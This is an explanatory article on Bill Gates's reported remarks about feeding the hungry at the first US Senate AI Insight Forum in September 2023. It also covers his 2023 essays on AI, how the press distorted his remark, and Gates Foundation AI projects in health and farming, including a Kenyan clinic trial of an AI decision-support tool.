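# Bill Gates's remarks at the first Senate AI Insight Forum, September 2023

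## The Senate forum and Gates's published views before it

On 13 September 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates was one of 22 guests at the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting on artificial intelligence in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, had invited them to advise senators on what an AI law should do. He and three colleagues ran nine of these forums between September and December of that year.

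Gates talked about feeding the hungry, according to Schumer and guests who spoke to reporters. Little else is known about his remarks. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, wrote that the public knew little about the forum except from official statements, guests' remarks to the press and leaks. The best guides to Gates's views on AI that autumn are therefore two long essays he had already published on his website, Gates Notes, in March and July.

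### Why Schumer wanted more than hearings

Congress normally learns about a subject through committee hearings, where witnesses read opening statements and then each member asks questions for five minutes. Schumer argued that this was too slow and too scattered for AI in a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Senate Democrats published the speech as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He said AI would have turned into something new by the time Congress acted on the usual path. Lawmakers had decades of experience with labour or health care but almost none with AI, and even the experts were unsure which questions to ask.

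Schumer planned to have developers, executives, scientists, union leaders and critics debate around one table while senators listened. He hoped to do years of work in months. When his host asked for a timeline, he refused to set a deadline but said he expected it to take "months", according to the CSIS (2023) transcript.

Senate committees would still write the bills, and the forums were to give them a base of knowledge to draft from. In a speech to the Senate a week before the first forum, Schumer said that committees had already held at least eight hearings on AI (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*).

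He also gave the forums a set of aims, the SAFE Innovation Framework. A one-page summary from Senate Democrats lists five:

- Security: protect the country from adversaries who use AI, and protect workers from job loss.
- Accountability: deal with misinformation, bias, copyright and legal liability.
- Foundations: keep AI in line with democratic values, protect elections, and stop China's government from writing the rules.
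- Explain: decide what AI developers must tell the government and the public.
- Innovation: keep the United States in the lead.

These were headings for legislation, with most of the content still to be written. In the June speech Schumer left open how much the government should spend and how to balance private AI systems against open ones. He called innovation the "north star" but argued that it needed guardrails, because people who thought AI was unsafe would slow innovation or stop it. He doubted that companies would adopt guardrails on their own if their competitors did not have to. By September, 15 companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which were not legally binding. Miller notes that eight of the 15 signed up the day before the forum.

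Schumer opened the forum by describing two kinds of innovation, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, which Senate Democrats published. The first, which he usually called transformational, meant AI that finds cures, improves education or protects the global food supply. The second, "sustainable" innovation, meant the tools and laws that make AI accountable, transparent and secure. Schumer had thus made food part of his case for AI before Gates spoke, as he had done with hunger in June.

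### The day

Schumer hosted the forum with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Most of the famous guests ran technology companies: Elon Musk of Tesla and X, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, also lists the heads of the Motion Picture Association, the screenwriters' union, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation. Civil rights groups and the defence industry were also represented. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, was the only academic.

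Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion, as Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*. Senators could attend but could not ask the guests questions. The organisers kept out the press and the public.

Heinrich's office, NPR and Miller all count 22 guests, which fits the "almost two dozen" in the Associated Press report by Jalonick and O'Brien. Schumer put the number of senators at over 60, in comments that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, while Miller says more than 65. The accounts differ more on the forum's length. *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023), from Senator Todd Young's office, describes an all-day event, and Miller implies six hours, but ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington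 for First AI Insight Forum* (2023) gives three hours. NPR mentions two sessions with a lunch break between them, so ETCentric may have counted only one.

Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a newsletter, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, that the forums "are considered classified". This appears to confuse them with a classified briefing on AI that, according to NPR, senators had received earlier in the year. After leaving the forum, guests talked freely to reporters about parts of it.

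### Objections to the format

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the forum but questioned why the organisers had barred the press and objected that senators had to sit and "ask no questions". She told Axios that big technology companies were getting "special treatment", in remarks that Fortune (2023) repeated. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he would stay away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He saw no reason to invite monopolists to advise Congress on how to make them richer and then shut the public out. The day before the forum, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had led a hearing on AI legislation with industry and outside experts, and its full transcript is public.

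According to Fortune, Schumer defended the format by saying that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. That is a good reason to invite experts, but it does not explain why nobody else could listen. The ban on questions is easier to defend, since giving 65 senators five minutes each would have taken almost five and a half hours. Schumer told reporters that later forums might be open to the public, according to Axios (2023), but Miller still described the series as private when it ended in December.

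Critics also objected to the guest list. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, did not attend. She estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and found it hard to see how they could represent the broader public. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) put Gates's fortune at $134 billion, which would be about a quarter of that total. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said this was the group to assemble for photographs with AI celebrities, but not for understanding AI.

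Schumer called the group "very balanced" in his opening remarks. Raji was more guarded. She said the organisers had taken a lot of care over balance and the room was "as balanced as it could be", but she cared more about whom the senators would listen to afterwards. Miller's estimate that around 60 per cent of the guests were public figures from high-profile technology companies supports the critics. Still, a union president had the same three minutes as Musk, and Raji used her place at the forum to stress harms that AI was already causing.

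### Gates's own position

Jalonick and O'Brien introduced Gates as a former chief executive of Microsoft. He had left the company's board in 2020 and held no office there by 2023. In spring 2023, GeekWire described him as co-founder of Microsoft and co-chair of the Gates Foundation. Gates called philanthropy his full-time job, and he funds work on health, farming and poverty through the foundation.

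Gates nevertheless had ties to the industry. He had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016, and Microsoft had since put $13 billion into the company. Pringle adds that Gates had just helped create another AI "unicorn", a private start-up worth at least $1 billion. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI sat at the same table as Gates on 13 September. In his July essay, Gates disclosed that he funds educational work he recommends there, but he praised OpenAI's research on false answers without mentioning Microsoft's stake or his own investment in AI.

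### The March essay: who benefits

*The Age of AI has Begun* starts with Gates's mid-2022 challenge to OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for US school pupils, without specific training on the questions. He expected this to take two or three years. Within months the model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, and an outside examiner who marked the whole paper gave it the top grade. Gates considered the advance as important as the graphical user interface, the windows and icons he had first seen in 1980.

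Most of the essay is about inequity. Gates wrote that five million children under five die every year, nearly all of them born in poor countries and most from preventable causes. He found it hard to imagine a better use for AI than saving them. He also expected AI to help health workers and farmers in those countries. In the United States, he thought the best opportunity to reduce inequity was in education, especially mathematics.

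Gates wrote that market forces, left alone, will not produce AI products that help the poorest and are more likely to do the opposite. He therefore argued that governments and philanthropy have to supply the money and policies that direct AI toward the problems of people who cannot pay. On this view, legislatures have to do more than limit AI's harms. The argument also supports a role for the Gates Foundation, but its premise about markets is hard to dispute for diseases and crops that matter mainly to poor people.

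Gates also thought governments should help workers move into new roles, work with companies to limit malicious uses, and regulate medical AI. He wanted people to test medical AI very carefully, even if that slowed its adoption. He was less worried about machines escaping human control, which he called possible but no more urgent than before the recent breakthroughs. He thought AI able to do everything a human brain can do might be a decade or a century away. Musk, who had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, was unimpressed by Gates's writing on AI. Pringle quotes him calling Gates's understanding of the subject "limited".

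### The July essay: what could go wrong

In July, Gates turned to the dangers of AI in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. It takes up five worries he said he heard most often, and for each, it offers remedies and some reason for hope.

| Risk | Remedies | Why Gates thought it manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and misinformation that sway elections | Detection software; laws on which deepfakes are legal and how to label them | People learned to distrust email scams; AI can spot fakes as well as make them |
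| Cyberattacks, and an arms race in cyberweapons | The latest tools for security teams; perhaps a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Defenders can use AI too; nuclear non-proliferation rules, despite their faults, helped to prevent all-out nuclear war |
| Job losses | Support and retraining from governments and businesses | Offices adapted to the personal computer; demand for teachers and carers will last |
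| Bias and invented facts | Human values and better reasoning in the models; more diverse designers; users who check the output | Models can learn over time to tell fact from fiction |
| Students who let AI write for them | Lessons that use AI openly, including exercises in checking its claims | Mathematics teaching adapted to the pocket calculator |

The right-hand column relies mostly on precedent, and Gates's main example is cars. The first crash happened soon after the first cars appeared, and societies responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. This is uneven evidence. It shows that people have brought dangerous technologies under control before, but it doesn't show how long that took or how many died in the meantime, and Gates conceded that with AI "we need to move fast". The example is also less reassuring than the essay's title,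 because governments had to make and enforce every rule on his list.

He also argued that people could use AI to police AI. He acknowledged that when someone builds a deepfake detector, someone else defeats it and the cycle starts again. He did not expect perfect success, but he thought people would not be helpless.

Gates rejected a pause for the same reason. He wrote that criminals and would-be bioterrorists would not stop building tools, so the effort to stop them should not slow down either. Pringle took this as a dig at the letter Musk had signed. Gates's objection only partly answers that letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for six months. Security teams could have kept using and improving existing systems. The objection would be stronger if attackers could have trained more powerful models during the pause,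 but Gates did not argue that they could.

When Gates argued in his July essay that the risks are manageable, he set aside AI that can learn any task and the question of whether anyone should build it. He said only that such long-term risks should not crowd out the immediate ones. The essay offers no remedy for existential risk, which Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt both raised at the forum, according to people who were there.

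Gates ended the July essay with advice for three groups. Governments should build up expertise so they can write informed laws, and should decide how far to work with other countries. Companies should protect privacy, reduce bias, keep their technology from criminals and tell customers when they are dealing with a machine. Everyone else should follow the subject closely enough to debate it. Much of this matches Schumer's framework, which also covers elections, jobs and bias. The July essay does not mention copyright, legal liability or competition with China, which are all on Schumer's list. In the two essays, Gates did not endorse a bill, propose a US regulator or say how much public money his plans for the poor would need.

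## What Gates said on 13 September 2023 and how it was reported

Each guest had three minutes to speak, enough for about 400 words. Only two of Gates's points became public. He talked about feeding the hungry, and he joined an argument over open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Nearly every news report repeats the remark about hunger, but the one about open-source AI has better sources.

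### The hunger remark

The main account is *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, in which Schumer told reporters that "Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry." Schumer did not say whether Gates meant better crops, advice for farmers or food aid, or how AI would help. Two sentences later he said that "some of the people in the room" had talked about the subject, so Gates may not have been the only one.

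Schumer is the source for most news reports of the remark. Brian Fung's CNN report, *Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg meeting in Washington*, names him as the source, as does SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023). The Wall Street Journal, which spoke to Schumer after the forum, also credited him with the claim that AI could help address world hunger.

The Associated Press may be an exception. Jalonick and O'Brien included the sentence "Gates talked about feeding the hungry" in a list of remarks they credited to "attendees who spoke about it". There is reason to doubt that this is independent confirmation. The wording is Schumer's, minus Gates's first name, and an earlier version of the AP story, which Fortune carried the same day, attributed a similar list, which did not include Gates, to one anonymous attendee. The reporters may have added him after hearing Schumer,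 or another attendee may have told them the same thing.

Gates very probably said something about hunger. Schumer said so publicly that day, and 21 other guests and more than 60 senators could have contradicted him. But Schumer gave only the subject of Gates's remarks, not his argument.

Some other guests left a fuller record. CNN obtained the prepared remarks of Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, and Meta released a transcript of Zuckerberg's. For the second forum, in October, Schumer's office posted guests' statements online in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. No similar page is known for the first. The Senate AI Working Group, the forum's four hosts, later wrote that the appendix to its policy roadmap links to attendees' written statements, but none of the news reports quotes one by Gates.

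None of these accounts mentions Gates talking about global health either. Schumer said "one of the others" had brought up curing cancer, and Cecilia Kang of The New York Times reported that Pichai had highlighted AI's potential in health and energy. Gates may well have mentioned health, which takes up much of his March essay, but the evidence for his views on it comes from his writing rather than the forum.

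### The argument over open-source AI

Bloomberg, citing people in the room, reported in The Japan Times (2023) that Gates, Zuckerberg and Altman differed on the risks of open-source AI research. Kang, who also relied on attendees, reported that Gates and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had raised the security risks. Schumer did not mention open-source AI in his comments outside the forum, so neither report relies on those comments.

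Open models raise a security worry because a company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it, or see what they do with it. At the forum, Tristan Harris, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the industry, said his organisation had got Llama 2, Meta's open model, to describe a way to make dangerous biological compounds. Zuckerberg reportedly answered that people could already find such instructions on the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, he accepted that open models carry risks but argued that they give many more people access to tools that only a handful of companies can build.

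Gates's reported concern fits his July essay, in which he worried about criminals and would-be bioterrorists using AI. Neither Kang nor Bloomberg says whether he wanted to restrict open models or only to have companies test them better. Restrictions would have hurt Meta much more than Microsoft or OpenAI.

### Schumer's case for public money

Schumer used the hunger remark to support government spending. He told reporters it was clear that "there needed to be some government help" with transformational innovation. His examples were Gates on hunger, another guest on cancer, and others on national security. He then said one person had called for "a lot of money, $32 billion".

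This argument is incomplete, because a good use of AI needs public money only if companies would not pay for it anyway. Gates had addressed this in March, when he wrote that markets neglect products for the poorest people. That is a strong argument for funding work on food in poor countries, but a weaker one for cancer treatments, which can earn companies a great deal. No account records whether Gates repeated the point to the senators or asked them for money.

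Schumer had made food part of his case before Gates spoke, so Schumer may have picked out the part of Gates's three-minute remarks that fit that case.

Nothing links the $32 billion to Gates. Schumer had named Gates three sentences earlier but attributed the figure only to "one person", and Fung wrote of "one unnamed attendee". After the second forum, Rounds said AI development would need $8 billion, $16 billion and $32 billion in three successive years. An article posted by Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, traces those estimates to the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt chaired that commission and was a guest at the first forum, so he is a more likely source than Gates, but this is a guess.

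### Gates's post the next day

On 14 September Gates wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that the potential of AI was "limitless", but that this depended on government, the private sector and civil society working together to "maximize the technology's benefits and minimize its risks". This is the only known comment on the forum in his own words, and it does not mention hunger.

Computer Weekly's *US Congress meeting paves way to responsible AI* noted that Gates had mirrored Schumer's phrasing. Schumer had indeed warned in his opening speech, as published by Senate Democrats, that without Congress "we will neither maximize AI's benefits, nor minimize its risks". But Schumer said that only Congress could achieve both aims, though with outside help, whereas Gates listed government as one of three partners, much as he had divided his advice in July among governments, companies and everyone else.

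His sentence is therefore equally compatible with a strict law and with voluntary cooperation. TheCable's *AI is limitless but needs regulations to minimise risks, says Bill Gates* presented it as a call for regulation. That is a fair description of his July essay, which the Nigerian news site also quotes, but the post does not mention regulation, an agency, a licence, a safety test or a bill.

Other guests took positions specific enough for a senator to write into a bill or oppose. Hemmadi (2023), in the Canadian outlet The Logic, reported that Altman wanted a licensing regime and that Krishna thought it would stifle innovation. In remarks CNN obtained, Krishna proposed regulating risky uses of AI and not just the algorithms. Musk told reporters that a standalone regulator was likely at some point. Senator Warren complained that everybody at the forum was agreeing on safety and innovation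 and asked them to "put something real on the table", a complaint that could also be made about Gates's post.

### The show of hands

Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters that "every single person" raised a hand, which would include Gates. Saying no would have been awkward in front of rivals, union leaders and most of the Senate.

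Saying yes committed the guests to little, because the question didn't specify which part of government should act, what it should require or when. A guest could have had in mind a licence for every powerful model, or some technical standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. IBM, Nvidia and Palantir had joined the White House's voluntary commitments the day before, but according to Miller, nobody proposed or promised any new ones at the forum. A Washington Post report in the Press Herald described unanimous agreement that government had to intervene but "little apparent consensus" on how.

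Attendees disagreed about whether they had discussed a new agency. Jalonick and O'Brien list one among the ideas raised. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, told CNN that "there was no discussion of that". Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, said in a statement that the forum had "reinforced" the need for an independent agency to regulate AI and social media (News From The States, *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*).

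At a press conference the next day, Rounds described a more modest suggestion from the meeting, a single body of experts who could advise the agencies and Senate committees. He had told reporters at the forum that the Senate was "not ready to write the regs today".

The vote was still of some use to Schumer, who reminded guests of it when he opened the second forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Miller's outlet, Tech Policy Press, that the vote had set a baseline and that the question was now what to regulate and how. It also became harder for a company whose chief executive had raised a hand to tell senators that it wanted no regulation.

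### How the claim changed in the press

Other outlets added details when they repeated the hunger remark. Gizmodo's *The Usual Suspects of Big Tech Claim AI Will Kill Us All* went furthest, describing Gates as "reportedly saying that generative AI systems will—somehow—end world hunger". Both the promise to end hunger and the reference to generative AI, which produces text or images, go beyond what Schumer told reporters.

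| Outlet or speaker | What Gates is supposed to have said | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Schumer, 13 September | He talked about feeding the hungry | Schumer was there |
| Jalonick and O'Brien (AP), 13 September | The same | Attendees |
| Fung (CNN) | AI has the potential to feed the hungry | Schumer |
| SiliconANGLE, 13 September | AI could help create ways to address world hunger | Schumer |
| Fortune, 14 September | AI can help solve humanitarian problems, such as world hunger | None ("reportedly") |
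| Gizmodo | Generative AI will end world hunger | None ("reportedly") |
| Fortune, 19 September | AI could help address world hunger | None |

The last row has a cautious claim but no attribution. Within six days, Schumer's brief paraphrase was being presented as established fact, although reporters could not attend the meeting. Gizmodo's error is larger but easier to spot, because the writer was plainly making fun of the idea. Someone who says that AI could help with hunger might mean better weather forecasts for farmers. Ending hunger would also require solutions to war, poverty and bad government, and nobody present is on record as saying that Gates promised to end it.

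Many of the same reports contrasted Gates with Musk. *Musk and Gates Offer Senate Dueling Visions of AI*, a PYMNTS article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, is the clearest example. It contrasts Gates's hopes with Musk's account of warning Chinese officials that a sufficiently intelligent AI would end the Communist Party's rule over China. Hemmadi instead contrasted Musk's belief that AI threatens human existence with Gates's view that its drawbacks are manageable. Gates held that view in July, but no attendee is on record as hearing him repeat it at the forum.

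Gates and Musk did disagree about AI, as their earlier public comments show, but no account describes them debating each other on 13 September. Each guest chose a topic, and Gates's talk about hunger was not a reply to Musk's warning about extinction. Musk's most quoted line, that there is "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", came from his comments to reporters after the session, although attendees told AP that he had raised existential risk inside too. He also called the chance low. The contrast between the two men leaves out Gates's reported concern about open-source AI, which puts him among the guests who warned of dangers. PYMNTS itself pointed out that both men wanted the government involved in regulation.

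### Whom Raji was checking

Raji, the forum's only academic, posted afterwards that she had spent most of her time there fact-checking claims about what AI could do. Gizmodo reported her post right after writing that outside researchers had to bring "many of Musk's and Gates's comments back down to earth", so a reader could easily conclude that Raji had corrected Gates on hunger.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that she was fact-checking Gates. Gizmodo made that connection itself, and its summary of her post does not say whose claims she checked. Bloomberg reported that, according to people in the room, she had pushed back against Musk. She did not mention Gates or hunger in the comments that AP published. She may have objected to something Gates said, but Musk is the only person attendees named.

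## AI against hunger and disease: Gates's claims and the results since

Schumer told reporters that Gates had talked about feeding the hungry, but did not say how AI would help. Gates has partly explained this in essays and talks from 2023 onwards. In them, AI mostly gives a farmer, a nurse or a scientist better information. Somebody then has to act on it, often with scarce seeds, medicines or money. A large study in Kenya showed that AI can improve decisions in clinics, but it did not show that patients became healthier.

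### From the tool to the farm

Gates gave farming only a few sentences in his March 2023 essay. He wrote that AI could help develop better seeds for local conditions, advise farmers on what to plant given their soil and weather, and help develop drugs and vaccines for livestock. He thought these uses would matter even more as climate change put more pressure on subsistence farmers.

AI reaches farmers most directly through advice. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026) has a picture of Y.S. Annapurna, who grows bananas on half an acre in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. She photographs a diseased leaf with her phone, and an app identifies the disease. If the app is right and she can find and afford the treatment, she can act early, lose fewer plants and have more bananas to eat or sell.

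Weather forecasts help in a similar way. A farmer who depends on rain has to choose a crop, a sowing date and an amount of fertiliser before she knows how the season will turn out. If she sows after a few early showers and the main rains come weeks later, the seeds may die and she then has to buy more. With a reliable forecast she can wait, or plant something that needs less water. AI weather models learn from decades of observations and cost much less to run than traditional simulations of the atmosphere, so more countries can afford them. But the forecast has to be accurate for her district and reach her before she buys seed and fertiliser.

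In early 2026 Gates predicted that AI would soon give poor farmers better advice on weather, prices, crop diseases and soil than the richest farmers get today, according to GeekWire. Better advice alone would not let poor farmers irrigate, insure their crops or borrow against next year's harvest, as rich farmers can.

Seed research takes longer to pay off. AI can help breeders predict which plants will do well in a given climate, so they need to grow fewer in field trials. Someone then has to multiply the seed and sell it at a price smallholders can afford. In March 2023 Gates wanted governments and philanthropy to give companies incentives to share what they learn from AI about the crops and livestock of poor countries. At the Doha Forum in December 2025, he said that better tools and genetics for African farmers could make agriculture a key driver of economic growth, according to TRT World's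 *'AI will transform creativity, education, and healthcare,' Bill Gates tells Doha Forum* (2025).

### From the tool to the patient

Sub-Saharan Africa lacks nearly six million health workers, according to GeekWire, and many people in poor countries never see a doctor. Gates therefore wants AI to help the health workers these people do see.

In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Gates describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a community health worker in Rwanda who goes from home to home and has to judge whether a family can treat a fever themselves or a child is in danger, often without tests or a doctor to ask. He thinks an AI tool on her phone could help her recognise a dangerous pattern, decide when to refer a patient and predict which medicines will run out. The child benefits if the advice is right, the family can get to a clinic, and the clinic has the medicine.

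Ultrasound normally takes a skilled operator, but in March 2023 Gates pointed to efforts to build AI-powered machines that people could use with minimal training. In April 2025 he told a summit in Kigali by video that finding high-risk pregnancies in rural Africa would show who needed to be at a health centre, allAfrica reported. *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya* (2026), the Gates Foundation's account of handheld ultrasound there, says that getting a small device to a trained health worker takes "a much larger partnership".

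In his 2023 CNN essay *Why I'm optimistic about the future of AI*, Gates described a language model that the Indian organisation ARMMAN was building for health workers who look after high-risk pregnancies. It works in English and Telugu and adjusts its answers to the user's experience. Gates warned that such projects had a long way to go, that they could lose quality as they grew, and that a confident false answer could be disastrous in medicine.

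He was bolder in a talk on 7 December 2023. The Economic Club of New York's *Peter G. Peterson Leadership Excellence Award Dinner* (2023) records him describing a "dream" in which someone in Africa who would never get a doctor's advice gets it from software on a phone, at the same quality as in a rich country. When the moderator raised AI's mistakes, Gates said they were manageable as long as a doctor made the final check. These two statements do not fit together well, because the person in his example has no doctor to make that check.

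Besides posting about the September forum on X, Gates discussed it in the same talk. There he called the politicians' interest constructive and said he wasn't sure why some of the guests had attended. He did not mention hunger when he described the meeting.

AI could also speed up the search for drugs and vaccines. Gates said in March 2023 that software can already search biological data for a germ's weak points and design a drug to attack them, and he expected later tools to predict side effects and doses. He wanted researchers to use these tools on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which mostly affect people who cannot pay much. A promising molecule still has to go through laboratory tests and human trials, and then someone has to manufacture it cheaply and deliver it.

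An example Gates gave in New York shows how much the steps after discovery matter. When he began studying child deaths in the 1990s, a vaccine already existed against rotavirus, the main cause of deadly diarrhoea. Children in rich countries were getting the vaccine, though they were very unlikely to die of the disease, while many children in poor countries died without it. Faster discovery would not have solved that problem, because the remaining work was to bring the price down to about a dollar and get the vaccine to the children.

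Asked what excited him most, Gates described a non-AI project: two drugs, costing about $2, for women who bleed heavily after giving birth, and a plastic drape that shows how much blood they have lost. He said the treatment worked so well that the trial ended early.

### What the foundation has funded

The Gates Foundation started with small grants. In August 2023, a month before the forum, it chose 48 AI projects in health, farming and education to receive up to $100,000 each, GeekWire reported. It had planned to spend $3 million but raised the total to $5 million because so many people applied. DevelopmentAid reported more than 1,300 proposals, so fewer than one in 25 succeeded. The winners came from 17 low- and middle-income countries. A grant of that size can pay for a prototype and a small test, but not for a national service.

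The next step was a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (January 2026) announced $50 million in funding and technology for 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them. The programme starts in Rwanda and is supposed to reach all the clinics by 2028, according to Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*. The $50 million averages $50,000 per clinic, but part of it is technology and technical support, so the clinics' own budgets will grow by less. A $200 million partnership with Anthropic followed a few months later, according to Rinaldi (2026), in *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*.

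In September 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the rough division:

| Area | Share | Approximate sum over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Education, including in US classrooms | 40% | $400 million |
| Health care, including drug and vaccine discovery | 40% | $400 million |
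| Farming, including tailored advice for smallholders | 10% | $100 million |
| Shared data, including in neglected languages | 10% | $100 million |

So farming gets a quarter of what health gets, although most reporters linked Gates with hunger after the forum. AI is also a small part of the foundation's farm spending. GeekWire reported a separate $1.4 billion to help farmers facing extreme weather.

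The money for data addresses early language models' reliance on English. More than 90 per cent of their training data came from English-language sources, according to the announcement. A farmer who speaks only a local language may get poor advice from such a model, or none. Gates justified the spending by repeating his 2023 argument that companies left to the market will build the best tools for those who can pay.

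### The Nairobi clinic study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an early 2025 test of the kind of help for clinic staff that Gates had described. The test took place at Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice.

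Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's electronic record. Each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A green mark means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow one comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician has to read a red alert before going on but still makes the decision. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to drop an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

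Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Across nearly 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians used AI and 49 worked without it. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

| What the doctors rated | Reduction in errors with AI | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
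| Medical history and examination | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These are large effects for a tool that mostly doesn't interrupt clinicians. Judging by these figures, clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half, so there was a lot to improve. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. They found no case in which its advice had caused harm.

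The results for patients are less clear. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but the result does not rule out a benefit. Any benefit would have been hard to detect, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway and only about 39 per cent of patients answered the call. The study was not designed to detect a change in deaths, the measure Gates cares about most.

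Part of the improvement may also be in record-keeping. The doctors on the panel judged only the records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write down missing details. That could explain why medical histories improved most, but it is a less convincing explanation for the better choice of treatments.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, chose the doctors on the panel and employs several of its authors. Random assignment and blind rating reduce the risk of bias, but a trial run by people with no stake in the product would be more persuasive.

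It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to the clinics Gates has in mind. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies on site. Even there, the tool had little effect in the first month. Clinicians ignored many red alerts until managers began coaching them, recruiting enthusiastic colleagues to help and showing each clinician how they compared with others. All of this would be harder in a rural clinic with unreliable electricity and one overworked nurse.

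Funders might also consider simpler systems without AI. In 2019 and 2020 Penda introduced one that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, it raised the share of care that followed the guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. AI Consult covers many more conditions, but a clinic that has neither system might gain a great deal from starting with the cheaper one.

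### What would count as success on a farm

The foundation's September announcement and its summary of the Goalkeepers report give no comparable result for farmers. They describe what farmers can learn from AI tools, but give no figures for larger harvests, higher incomes or fewer hungry families.

The effects of forecasts on farmers are harder to measure than errors in a medical record. Researchers first have to check whether a forecast was accurate, then whether farmers who received it planted differently from similar farmers who did not. To find out whether the change in planting paid off, they have to measure the value of the harvest and subtract what the farmer spent on it, preferably over several seasons, because a forecast that helps in a dry year may make no difference in a normal one.

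If many farmers in a district grow more maize, the price may fall, which is good for families who buy their food but less good for the farmers who sell it. A trial with a few hundred farmers would measure the gain in their harvests but not the change in price, which appears only when most of the district uses the advice.

### "Three years or so"

In his 2023 year-end letter, Gates guessed that high-income countries were 18 to 24 months away from "significant levels of AI use by the general population" and that African countries would reach a comparable level in "three years or so". Fox Business' *Bill Gates predicts 2024 elections around the world will be ‘turning point’* quotes the same words. Counting from December 2023, high-income countries would reach that level in the second half of 2025 and African countries around December 2026. Gates considered this gap of 12 to 18 months short compared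 with earlier technologies.

The forecast is hard to judge because Gates did not define "significant". He may well have been right if it means that many people in African cities have tried a chatbot on their phones, but the standard is much higher if it means that the same share of people use AI regularly in Nigeria as in the United States. Averages for the whole continent would also hide large differences between, say, Nairobi and a village without a reliable phone signal.

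Statements by Gates and his foundation in 2026 suggest that Africa has not caught up in the uses of AI he cares about most. In Rwanda in July, he urged that AI reach Africa early and warned that health inequalities would grow if it came only after rich countries had benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). In September the Gates Foundation wrote that tools in local languages, local data and the skills to use them were still "far from universal". It thought decisions over the next 12 to 18 months could determine who benefits. Gates and the foundation are asking for more investment, so they have a reason to stress the gap. Still, the foundation's largest clinic programme with OpenAI runs until 2028, past the date in his forecast.

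### War, poverty and cuts in aid

Many of Gates's critics think he has misunderstood hunger. *Food, Farming, and Africa*, an open letter to Gates in Janata Weekly, argues that the world already grows enough food for everyone, that he wrongly blames low productivity, and that the main task is to give people fairer access to the food that exists. The letter is about his farming work in general, but the same objection applies to AI that helps farmers grow more.

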